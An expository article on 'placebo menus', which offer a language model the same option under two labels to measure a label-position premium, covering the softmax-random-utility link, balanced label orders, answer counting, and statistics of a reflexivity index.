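# Placebo menus: testing whether a language model's choices follow the label instead of the option

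## What a placebo menu is and what it tests

A placebo menu is a question that offers a language model the same option twice under different labels. In a typical one, the model is told to pick a financial portfolio for the year and to "reply with A or B only". Both options have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation (a measure of how much returns vary around their average) of 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model completes the sentence.

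Both options describe the same portfolio, so neither answer is a mistake. A chooser that weighed only return and risk would have no reason to favour one letter, and over many such questions it should choose A and B about equally often. If a model answers A nine times in ten, that preference must come from the letter, the option's place in the list, or both.

The term "placebo menu" comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026). They presented twelve models with menus of portfolios and ran six tests of rational choice on the answers. One test, for instance, checks whether a model's rankings are ever circular. Placebo menus are used to test "reflexivity", the requirement that an option be worth exactly as much as itself. Most of the models fail this test badly.

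Placebo menus have a practical purpose because researchers now run choice experiments on language models, inferring what a model prefers from its selections among listed options. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used games in which one player decides how to divide a sum. Most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experiments on people usually find. Researchers who label the options in such a study assume that the model's answer is informative about the option behind the label. In a blog post about the portfolio paper, Buchanan argues that before testing whether people can impose their preferences on AI agents, we should ask whether those agents have preferences in any consistent sense.

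### From scores to a letter

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a setting called temperature, raises the number e to the power of the result, and divides by the sum of all such terms so that the probabilities add up to one. The software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring token, and a very high one spreads them almost evenly over the vocabulary.

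In a forced one-token choice, the experimenter counts only the first token after the cue. The model has no room to reason aloud, and it cannot reply that the two portfolios are the same. Buchanan and Foster liken the result to the fast, associative judgement that psychologists call System 1. They use the capital letters A and B because each is a single token for every model in their sample. Some probability can still leak to other tokens (one of the twelve models, Llama 3.1 70B, put about a quarter of it there). Among the valid answers, though, the probability of A depends only on the two logits, u_A and u_B:

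P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / temperature))

Suppose a model gives A a logit of 12 and B a logit of 11. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. That probability is about 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% at a temperature of 2. Logits of 2 and 1 would give the same percentages, because only the gap between them matters. If the logits are equal, the probability is 50% at any temperature.

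The economist Daniel McFadden set out this formula in 1972 to describe human choice. It belongs to a family called random utility models, in which each option has a fixed value to the chooser, a random disturbance raises or lowers that value on each occasion, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The randomness accounts for people who take the bus on some mornings and the car on others, though nothing obvious has changed. An economist can estimate the fixed values by observing many choices and assuming a particular probability distribution for the disturbances.

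Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is exactly such a model. Sampling from softmax is equivalent to taking an independent random draw for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, multiplying the draw by the temperature, adding it to the token's logit, and picking the token with the highest total. With two options and A's draw held fixed, A wins if B's draw is less than A's draw plus (u_A − u_B) / temperature, and the Gumbel distribution gives the probability of this. Averaging that probability over all possible values of A's draw gives an integral that simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / temperature)), which is the formula above.

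Because of this match, anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) can read its fixed values directly, as logits from a single pass, whereas a person's are hidden. Closed models usually expose only their answers, so the experimenter has to ask the same question repeatedly and estimate the gap from the proportion of each answer.

*Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), a set of conference slides, presents the match between a language model's logits and the random utility model as a formal equivalence, not a metaphor. The equivalence is mathematically correct, but it holds for any logits, so it doesn't establish that the model has preferences over portfolios. A model that scored the letter A three points above B on every menu, regardless of the portfolios, would fit the random utility model perfectly, but its "utilities" would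 be for letters. Interpreting them as preferences over portfolios requires a further assumption that the architecture doesn't guarantee.

### The claim under test

The further assumption is that the score of an option depends on what the option is, and not on what it is called or where it stands. Write V_A for the value to the model of whatever portfolio stands under the letter A, and V_B likewise. The claim then says that

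u_A − u_B = kappa × (V_A − V_B)

where kappa, the scale parameter, is the number of logits that one unit of value is worth to a given model. If the claim is false in the simplest way, the right-hand side has an extra term: a bonus that the model gives to an option because of its label, its position or both. That bonus is the label-position premium.

On an ordinary menu, the effects of an option's content and its label are hard to tell apart. Suppose option A offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B offers a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. A model that answers A may be cautious, or it may favor whichever option comes first. To separate these explanations, a researcher would already have to know how the model trades return against risk, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out.

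A placebo menu avoids the problem by offering the same portfolio under both labels. V_A − V_B is then zero whatever the investor's attitude to risk, so nobody has to estimate a utility function. Kappa and temperature don't matter either, because scaling zero still gives zero. If the claim is true, every model should show a logit gap of zero and an even split for every portfolio. Any gap is the premium. If the logits of 12 and 11 in the earlier example had come from a placebo menu, the premium would be one logit.

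Temperature affects the split of answers only when there is a premium. As the temperature approaches zero, even a premium of a hundredth of a logit makes nearly every answer an A. A lopsided count is therefore good evidence that a premium exists, but it is hard to estimate the premium's size from the count without knowing the temperature.

Reflexivity is almost a formality in textbook consumer theory, because it is hard to imagine a shopper who ranks a basket of goods above itself. A language model can violate it because the model scores the token "A", and that score can depend on how the token was used in the training text. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment with survey questions in which the researchers shuffled both the order of the answers and the assignment of labels. They suspected that small models favour "A" because it so often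 begins an English sentence as a word. When they offered "I" as a label alongside "A", the small models leaned towards "I" instead, which supports that explanation. Using letters with similar frequencies in written English reduced the label bias somewhat, but the order of the answers then tended to influence the models more. A premium can therefore have more than one source, and a placebo menu that always prints A above B measures their combined effect.

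### Why "placebo"

According to *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, "placebo" first meant an ineffective remedy that a doctor prescribed to calm a worried patient, and later the inert treatment in a drug trial. Social scientists then borrowed the word for a check on their own methods, in which they look for an association that should be absent if the method is sound. In one of the paper's examples, Ukrainian precincts with a stronger signal for Russian television news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties. The news might have changed votes, or those places might have leaned towards Russia anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis with the signal for Russian sports channels and found no such pattern, which counts against the second explanation.

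The A/A test, used in website experiments, is more closely related to the placebo menu. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to two random groups of users and compares what they do. In an A/A test, both groups see the same page. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that any measured difference must then reflect chance or bias. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one comparison in twenty should raise a false alarm. A rate well above or below that points to a fault in the experimental system or its statistical assumptions. A/A tests can also catch problems such as the lingering effect of an earlier experiment on the same users.

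Chance also affects the results of a placebo menu when the experimenter sees only the model's answers. A model equally likely to choose A or B, asked twenty times, gives exactly ten of each only about 18% of the time. Logits, where they are available, remove this noise and also preserve the size of the gap between the options. In A/A testing, discarding the size of a difference means that many more tests are needed. Karhadkar, Klys and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Evaluating Variance Estimates with Relative Efficiency* that if each test yields only a pass or a fail, a platform needs around 2,500 tests to estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence.

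Epidemiologists borrowed the idea of negative controls from the laboratory, where experimenters repeat a procedure without its key ingredient. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, give the example of air pollution and deaths. Tuesday's pollution cannot cause deaths on Monday, so if it appears to raise Monday's death count, something else is producing the association. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a negative control of this sort must have no causal link to the exposure and must be open to the same biases as the outcome the researcher cares about.

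A placebo menu meets the requirement of no causal link better than almost any negative control in epidemiology, since two copies of one portfolio cannot differ in value. It may not meet the requirement of shared bias, because a model might follow the letter only when the options tie and ignore it when one portfolio is better. *Negative controls* describes this problem in medicine: a biased control need not mean that the main estimate is biased, and an unbiased control need not mean that it is unbiased. Eggers and colleagues argue that such a test is informative only if it fails more often when the assumption being tested is false than when it is true. By that standard, a placebo menu is a very strong test of the narrow claim that labels and positions do not affect an option's score. It is a weaker test of whether a preference estimate from ordinary menus can be trusted, and that use requires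 other evidence as well.

A placebo menu differs from a placebo pill in what it is compared with. In a drug trial, the placebo is the baseline for the drug, and researchers don't expect its effect to be zero. Hunter and colleagues point out that placebo treatments often have effects of their own. Decaffeinated coffee is a sensible placebo in a study of caffeine and blood pressure, yet drinking any fluid can temporarily raise some people's blood pressure. The trial therefore has to measure the placebo group's result and subtract it from the drug group's. A placebo menu has no drug to compare with, and its benchmark is an even split, which the experimenter knows before asking the model anything. It is closer to what Hunter and colleagues call a "null contrast-control", a comparison whose effect the researcher assumes to be zero.

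A patient in a blinded trial cannot tell the placebo from the drug, whereas the model can read both descriptions but has no way to answer that they match. The benchmark therefore assumes that a chooser with no preference picks at random. People do not always do this. A shopper choosing between two identical tins may take the nearer one every time without thinking it is better.

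## How to build placebo menus

### Which options to duplicate

Buchanan and Foster draw their ordinary menus from a grid of 170 portfolios, which combines 17 expected returns (2% to 18% in steps of one point) with 10 standard deviations (10% to 55% in steps of five). Their placebo menus pair each portfolio with itself, which makes 170 prompts per model. They run each prompt once on the open-weight models and 20 times on the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

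Duplicating a single portfolio would take less work, but it isn't enough because the label-position premium varies across the grid. On ordinary menus, Buchanan and Foster estimated that the small model Qwen 3 8B had a premium of 0.30 logits, favouring A, when they selected the menus for statistical efficiency, and about −0.99, favouring B, when they drew menus at random from the same grid. The larger Qwen 3 14B favoured A throughout, but less so as the average risk of the two options rose. Placebos built only from safe portfolios would therefore overstate its premium for a study that also covers risky ones.

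The wording of the prompt matters at least as much. Buchanan and Foster repeated their tests with a compact version that drops most of the conversational framing and lists the figures after a colon. On an average placebo, the favoured letter received about 96% of Ministral 3 8B's probability under the original wording and about 64% under the compact one. For Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from about 60% to 76%, and a third wording with neutral synonyms raised it to 91%. A placebo therefore needs to use exactly the same template as the menus it checks, including the instruction and the closing cue.

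To get an estimate that doesn't depend on any dataset, *SCOPE* (2025) measures a model's preference among positions by sending it many "null prompts", which have no meaningful content, and recording which slots it picks. The result may describe the model's general tendencies, but it seems a poor substitute for placebos made from the study's own options, because the premium varies so much with content and wording.

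### Separating the letter from the place

Buchanan and Foster's placebos can't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, because option A always appears above option B. Any list with its labels in alphabetical order has this problem. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 four-option questions, about twice the expected number. D was also always last, so testing a single ordering could not show whether the letter or the position caused this.

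Researchers often pair an ordinary menu with a mirrored one that swaps the contents of A and B. Mirroring a placebo menu produces the same prompt, because both options contain the same portfolio. The experimenter has to reorder the labels instead, printing option B above option A.

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same placebo 100 times in each order, at a temperature of 1, and gets these answers:

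| Order of the labels | Model chose the first line | Model chose the second line |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 80 (A) | 20 (B) |
| B above A | 40 (B) | 60 (A) |

The model chose A in 140 of 200 replies and the first line in 120 of 200, so the letter A and first place both seem to make an option more likely to be chosen. We can measure the two effects from the log-odds of A over B in each row, which are ln(80/20), or 1.39 logits, when A comes first, and ln(60/40), or 0.41, when B does. The letter favours A in both rows, while the place favours A in the top row and B in the bottom row. The letter therefore contributes half the sum of the two log-odds, 0.90 logits, and the place contributes half their difference, 0.49.

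If the model's choices had depended only on the letter, the results would have been 80 and 20 in the top row and 20 and 80 in the bottom one, whereas if they had depended only on the place, both rows would have been 80 and 20. The usual placebo menu produces only the top row, which is the same in all three cases.

The usual menu, with A on top, can also miss a premium. If the letter A and the second line each add one logit to an option, the two effects cancel on this menu, so the answers split evenly and the model passes. When B is on top instead, both effects favor A, and the combined two logits make the model answer A 88% of the time.

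This calculation assumes that the two contributions add, and that listing B before A doesn't affect the model's choice in some other way. The instruction "reply with A or B only" mentions A first in both versions, so any effect of that order is counted as part of the letter's contribution unless the experimenter varies that order too. Each extra feature doubles the number of prompts. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that crossed five such features, producing 32 versions of the prompt. GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions removed the bias.

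### Is it usually the letter or the place?

The best-known early evidence suggested that the letter labeling an option biases a model's choice. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on multiple-choice exam questions. It calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was labeled A, B, C or D, and measured bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this was 5.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

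They then shuffled the letters, so that B, for example, might label the first option or the last. If the model had been favoring positions, this should have made it choose the letters about equally often. The measure was 5.1, almost unchanged. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer, the measure fell to 1.0. They concluded that models give some letters a higher probability in advance, whatever those letters stand for.

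Without letters, a strong bias remained in some models, such as Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the bias rose slightly on two of the three tests, which Zheng and colleagues read as a sign that the effects of letter and position had been partly cancelling each other. Removing the letters also changes the task, since the model must now produce or score a whole answer. Shuffling the letters instead lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%, presumably because a list that runs B, D, A, C is odd to read.

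Later studies conflict on whether models favour an option's letter or its position. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* points to the letter, since its 43 models kept a substantial preference for "A" when the experimenters randomised where "A" stood. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), by contrast, models facing long lists of candidates favoured the early ones, even when the experimenters numbered the list backwards. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had a small vision-language model choose the best of three or four images. It chose the first one in 49% of calls, against 28% expected by chance, and further tests ruled out the label letters and the output format as the cause. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reverses the finding of Zheng and colleagues. When models wrote quiz questions themselves, removing the letters made them more likely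 to put the right answer first.

Buchanan and Foster report in a footnote that they tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found "no meaningful difference". If this applies to the placebo menus, it suggests that the premium in their experiment comes mostly from the option's position, because a preference for the letter "A" should have disappeared when the letter was replaced. But they give no figures, and the remark may refer to their estimates of risk aversion, from which they had already removed the premium by mirroring.

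These studies differ in task, model and number of options, so there may be no general answer. An experimenter who needs to know should run both label orders on the model being tested. A reversed list looks less odd when its labels have no natural order. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) used codes such as ZK and RV in changing orders, and found that one model chose the same code wherever it appeared in the list, while another always chose the first option.

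### How alike the two options should be

An exact duplicate has a certain benchmark, an even split. But real menus rarely offer the same thing twice, so a model may notice the repetition and treat the question as a trick or a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that language models acting as judges always declared a tie between two identical answers when allowed to.

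Repetition may also change the size of the first-place premium. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small Gemma 4 model two short documents that recommended rival words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Coming first gave a word an advantage of about 0.88 logits when the documents matched word for word apart from the recommendation, and 0.64 when their sentences had different structures. The test covered only 13 word pairs and used conflicting documents rather than identical options, but the result is a reason to suspect that exact duplicates exaggerate the premium.

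A paraphrase hides the repetition. One option might offer "an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%" and the other "a standard deviation of 20%, with returns of 8% expected". The model may now prefer one wording, so the experimenter has to rotate the wordings as well as the labels. That takes four prompts. Let g stand for the log-odds gap between A and B in each:

- g₁: A on top, first wording under A
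- g₂: A on top, first wording under B
- g₃: B on top, first wording under A
- g₄: B on top, first wording under B

The contributions are then

letter = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

place = (g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄) / 4

wording = (g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄) / 4

The remaining combination, (g₁ − g₂ − g₃ + g₄) / 4, should be close to zero if the three influences add. Fitch uses the same algebra and treats a large remainder as a warning that something in the design has leaked. The plain duplicate doesn't allow this check because its two prompts are just enough to estimate two contributions.

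A menu can also use functionally equivalent options, which describe the same thing in different terms. The second option could describe the same portfolio as $10,000 with an expected gain of $800 and a standard deviation of $2,000. If a preference remains after the experimenter has balanced labels and positions, it could mean that the model values the description and not just the portfolio, or that it failed to do the conversion. The answers alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

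Iso-utility options are different portfolios that the model should value equally according to its own estimated preferences. They resemble the close decisions in which a premium could do real harm. Buchanan and Foster include them in a robustness check, using the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. Take one portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 11% and 30%. The second has 3 more points of return, and its value of σ² + μ² is 557 higher, so the two tie for a model with a β of 3/557, or about 0.0054.

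The tie holds only for that model. Gemma 4 31B has an estimated β of about 0.0045, which gives the riskier portfolio about half a unit more utility than the other. At this model's scale of 1.48 logits per unit, the difference is 0.76 logits, so the model would choose the riskier portfolio 68% of the time even without a premium. An error in estimating β as large as the difference between the two models' values would have the same effect. Iso-utility menus must therefore be built separately for each model. They also need mirroring, which works here because the contents differ. These menus can test whether a premium persists among realistic options, but they can't replace the exact duplicate as the basic test because they assume the preferences being examined.

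### What counts as an answer

Buchanan and Foster place the closing cue, "I choose Option", at the start of the reply for open-weight models, so that the model continues a sentence it appears to have begun. For closed models, they put it at the end of the user's prompt. This slight difference is one reason for caution when comparing premiums across the two groups.

A model's vocabulary may contain several tokens for the same letter, such as "A", "A" with a space before it, and lower-case versions of both. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of every token that matches the label, ignoring spaces and capitals. For Llama 3.1 that means seven tokens for A and eight for B. Suppose the spaced versions of A and B both have a logit of 12, while the unspaced A has 11 and the unspaced B has 8. Counting only the spaced tokens would give a tie. Adding the probabilities of both versions gives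 A a combined logit of 12.31 and B one of 12.02, so A gets 57% of the answers.

Counting lower-case letters can overstate the probability of option A, because "a" is also an English word. It is unlikely to be an article after "I choose Option", but after a shorter cue such as "I choose", the model might be starting the phrase "a portfolio with", and that probability would be added to option A's. Labels that take more than one token are also a problem, because the probability of the first token is not the probability of the whole label. Fitch dropped the pair "Queue" and "Roster" for this reason.

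Some answers will fall outside the menu. The experimenter should exclude them from the split between A and B but report how many there were, because if a model often refuses to choose, the choices it does make may be unrepresentative. Satla and Nagaraj required at least 40 usable replies out of 50 before analysing a condition. A reply pointing out that the options are the same may begin with "Both", which a program that reads only the first character will record as a vote for B.

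A placebo menu should force a choice if the experiment it checks does, as most choice experiments do. A tie option belongs in a separate run, because it adds a third label with its own place in the list and removes from the count the cases in which the model detects no difference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judge models with and without an "Equal" response. When the judges had to choose, they picked the same slot in both orders, and so reversed their preference, for between 24% and 53% of pairs. The study counts these reversals separately from pairs in which a judge answers "Equal" in one order and picks a summary in the other.

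The placebo should also allow replies of the same length as the study it checks. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models write out, and argues that the models are more robust than they appear in first-token tests. A placebo scored on the first token is therefore weak evidence about a study that lets the model write a paragraph.

Buchanan and Foster send every prompt in a new session. In a continuing conversation, the model's earlier answers would be part of its input, and it might repeat them or alternate between the letters. Alternating would produce an even split even if the model were not indifferent to the label. Worked examples can also change a letter preference. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 30B avoided C when the prompt contained no examples and favoured it after five.

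### Menus with more than two options

With three identical options, an unbiased model should choose each a third of the time. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of its position, each label must appear in each position equally often. Three labels can be balanced with three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB), and four labels need at least four orders.

Using too few orders can make a label bias look like a position bias. If the labels A to D appear in only three rotations, A never reaches one of the four places. A model that always answers A will then never choose that place and will appear biased against it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows the corresponding problem for ordinary questions. A model that sticks to one answer spreads its choices evenly over the places only if that answer has appeared in each place equally often. The paper's rotations move the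 contents and leave the letters in alphabetical order, which suits exam questions but would have no effect on a placebo.

A smaller flaw of simple rotation is that B nearly always comes straight after A. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) uses a better set of four orders for the contents of its questions. Applied to labels, these orders are ABCD, BDAC, DCBA and CADB. Each label occupies each place once and comes straight after every other label once, so the effect of a neighbour averages out too.

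### Common errors and how they show

The most misleading error is to score placebos like the other menus. Researchers usually correct an ordinary menu by subtracting the mirrored gap from the original gap and halving the difference. On a placebo the two gaps are equal, so the result is zero however biased the model is. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by scoring each placebo in a single presentation. A related mistake is to count the mirrored placebo as new evidence. With an open-weight model, this shows up as pairs of results that agree to the last decimal place.

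Options that are meant to be identical sometimes differ by a stray space, or because one lists a return of "8%" and the other "8.0%". A sign of this is that the gap between how often the model picks each label changes when the two texts are swapped. A program can catch these differences by comparing the texts before the experiment starts.

Other errors leave traces of their own:

| Error | What appears in the data |
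|---|---|
| Counting only one spelling of each label | The labels have a low combined probability, although the model's written replies are valid |
| Reading only the first character of a reply | B wins more often than the logits predict, and the raw replies include "Both" |
| Asking all the questions in one conversation | Answers come in long runs or alternate, and a different order of questions changes the totals |
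| Cutting off unlikely tokens when sampling | A split of 92 to 8 in the logits becomes 100 to 0 in the answers |
| Using too few label orders | One place almost never wins until the experimenter adds the missing orders |
| Running placebos and ordinary menus on different model versions | Early and late repeats of the same placebo disagree by more than chance allows |

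## How to turn the answers into a measured premium

On a placebo menu, the log-odds gap g between A and B is the label-position premium, which is positive when the model favours A. How precisely an experimenter can measure it depends on what the model's developer exposes.

For an open-weight model, g can be calculated directly from the logits, without sampling error. Some closed models return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the first tokens. At a temperature of 1, subtracting B's log-probability from A's gives the same g. Buchanan and Foster needed only one query per placebo for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite because its interface returns log-probabilities. An interface that lists only the most likely tokens may omit a letter the model rarely picks, leaving the experimenter with only a lower limit for the gap.

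They sampled 20 answers to each placebo because the Anthropic and OpenAI interfaces gave no log-probabilities. If a model answers A 14 times and B 6 times, the estimated gap is ln(14/6), or 0.85 logits, but 20 answers leave a lot of room for error. A common measure of that error is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every true share that the count doesn't rule out at the 5% level. Here it runs from 48% to 85% for the share of A, or from −0.08 to 1.77 logits, so the model may have no premium or one of nearly two logits.

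### The reflexivity index

Buchanan and Foster summarise each placebo with a reflexivity index:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) removes the effect of any probability that went to other tokens. R is twice the less likely letter's share of that sum, so a split of 70 to 30 gives an R of 0.6. R is 1 when the two letters are equally likely and approaches 0 as one letter's share approaches 100%.

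The less popular letter's share is 1 / (1 + exp(|g|)), by the softmax formula, so doubling it gives

R = 2 / (1 + exp(|g|))

and solving for the gap gives

|g| = ln(2/R − 1)

The second formula converts a published score into logits. The three scores below are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B.

| R | Size of the gap, in logits | Split of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.836 | 0.33 | 58 to 42 |
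| 0.269 | 1.86 | 87 to 13 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 | 99.95 to 0.05 |

These conversions are only approximate, because each score is an average over 170 placebos and the formula is not linear. For example, two placebos with gaps of 0 and 4 logits have R values of 1 and 0.036. Those values average 0.518, which converts to 1.05 logits, but the average gap is 2. When the probabilities are exact and the gaps differ in size between menus, the converted figure is always smaller than the average gap size. Rounding adds uncertainty for scores near zero, where a printed 0.001 could mean a gap of anywhere from 7.2 to 8.3 logits.

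### What the index hides

R has no sign, so a model that strongly favours A and one that strongly favours B can get the same score. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports examples of both among 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-3.5 chose the first text in 11% of its answers in one run, while Llama 3.1 70B chose it in 92% in another. Treated as placebo results, these rates would give similar R values, 0.22 and 0.15, but signed gaps of −2.1 and +2.5 logits. Anyone who reports R should therefore report the signed gap too.

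The index also depends on temperature. A premium of one logit gives an R of 0.54 at a temperature of 1, 0.24 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 2. Scores from studies that sample at different temperatures therefore can't be compared directly. Multiplying each measured log-odds gap by its temperature converts it back to logits, but this is exact only if each label has a single token. When the experimenter adds up several spellings of a letter, lowering the temperature also changes how much the less likely spellings contribute.

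At the bottom of the scale, sampled answers no longer show how large the premium is. If all 20 answers are A, the estimated gap is infinite and R is zero, but the true share of A could be well below 100%. A true share p is compatible with this result if the observed share of 1 lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/20). Solving for p gives a lower limit of 20 / (20 + 1.96²), or about 84%, so the premium is at least 1.65 logits. Models with premiums of two and ten logits will usually both answer A all 20 times or close to it.

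More repeats raise the lower limit on the premium slowly. A hundred identical answers put the premium above 3.3 logits, but about 7,700 would be needed to put it above 7.6, the premium measured in a single pass for Qwen 3 14B. The near-zero scores of the sampled models therefore show that their premiums are large, but aren't enough to rank those models against the open-weight ones.

### An unbiased model does not score 1

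Another problem is that small samples bias R downward near the top of its scale. Even a model with no premium rarely splits twenty answers ten and ten, and a surplus of either letter lowers R. Since chance can't push R above 1, the model's average score will be below 1.

The size of the shortfall follows from an old result about coin tosses. With k answers of A out of 20, R equals 1 − |k − 10|/10, so the average R depends on how far k lies from 10 on average. Elezović (2026), in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation*, gives Abraham de Moivre's exact formula for this distance. For N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is

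2 × ν × (1 − p) × (the probability of exactly ν heads)

where ν is Np rounded up to a whole number. For 20 fair tosses, ν is 10, and the probability of exactly ten heads is 184,756 / 1,048,576, or 0.176. The average distance is therefore 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.176, or 1.76, and the average R is 1 − 0.176, or about 0.82.

This figure is a calculation from de Moivre's formula and not one of Buchanan and Foster's results, but it matters for reading their scores. A closed model with no premium whatever would average 0.82 under their sampling scheme, slightly below the 0.836 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a real lean of about 58 to 42. Converting 0.82 into logits would suggest a premium of 0.36 where none exists. The same calculation for other splits shows that the error fades as the lean grows:

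| True split | True R | Average R from 20 answers per menu |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The four models that Buchanan and Foster sampled all scored below 0.08, so this bias can't explain the models' failure. It would matter for a model trained to treat the labels equally, because that model's score could never show that the training had succeeded.

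Collecting more answers per placebo reduces the underestimate, but adding more placebos doesn't, because each placebo's score is still too low on average. With N answers per placebo, the expected score of an unbiased model is roughly 1 − √(2/(πN)), which is 0.92 for 100 answers and 0.97 for 1,000. A remedy that needs fewer answers is to count how often two answers to the same placebo match. For an unbiased model, half of all pairs match on average, however few answers there are, while for a model with a 90 to 10 lean, 82% do. Like R, this measure ignores the direction of the lean.

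### Averaging over placebos

Suppose a model has a gap of +2 logits on the safer half of the portfolios and −2 on the riskier half. The average signed gap is zero, which can hide the labels' effect, but the average size of the gap is 2 logits, and R is 0.24 on every menu. The signed average measures the overall push towards A in an experiment that uses these menus in these proportions, while the unsigned average measures the typical distortion on a single menu. The two will differ for any model whose premium changes direction with the content, so a report needs both, and preferably the gap for each placebo as well.

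With sampled answers, averaging the gaps menu by menu often fails because a menu whose answers are all the same has an infinite gap. The usual solution is to add up the answers across menus first, then take the logarithm of total As over total Bs. Maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, gives the same result for a random utility model with a constant bonus for A, since the options on a placebo menu differ only in their labels. However, opposite leanings cancel in the totals, so pooling would again give a premium of zero in the example above.

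### Repeating a prompt and adding new ones

The 3,400 answers, 20 for each of 170 placebos, are not 3,400 independent pieces of evidence about the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one prompt in fresh sessions may be independent draws from the model's probabilities for that prompt, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are. They show how the model responds to one portfolio in one wording, but not how much the response would change with another portfolio.

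Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ when each prompt receives m answers and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers (five from each of four models). The correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 answers were as informative as 407 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation can make confidence intervals much too narrow. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses as independent when computing its confidence intervals. It then calculated that they were as informative as about 1,716 independent responses, so the intervals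 were about 2.3 times too narrow.

Asking the same item again soon adds little information. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, repeated answers to one item can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between the repeated answers. At a correlation of 0.258, 20 answers are worth 3.4 independent ones, 100 are worth 3.8, and the limit is about 3.9. An experimenter with money for more queries should normally spend it on new placebos.

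The simplest safe analysis reduces each placebo to one number before calculating a standard error, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends for repeated answers in general. This correction is for claims about portfolios or wordings that the experimenter didn't test. If the experimenter is interested in just the 170 portfolios, only the noise within each placebo matters.

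Using logits removes the noise within each placebo, but results still vary from one placebo to another. To see how much the choice of menus mattered, Buchanan and Foster redrew their ordinary menus at random ten times for each open-weight model. The estimated premium varied across the draws with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.047 logits, so a random sample of several hundred menus is enough for a stable average.

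Closed models may also change between batches of queries. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that GPT-3.5 chose the first text in 11% of answers in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Repeats are therefore better spread over several sessions, since 20 answers collected in one minute would miss such a change.

### More than two options

With three or more identical options there is no single gap to report. One replacement is the total-variation distance from uniform, which is half the sum of the differences between each option's share and an equal share:

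TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

where pᵢ is the share of option i and K is the number of options. It equals the amount of probability that would have to move to make all the shares equal. If three options receive 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is 0.17, because 17 percentage points would have to move from the first option to the others. With two options, R is simply 1 − 2TV.

Another measure is the ratio of the most popular option's share to the least popular option's share. Its logarithm is the largest logit gap between any two options, so it is easier to compare with the two-option results.

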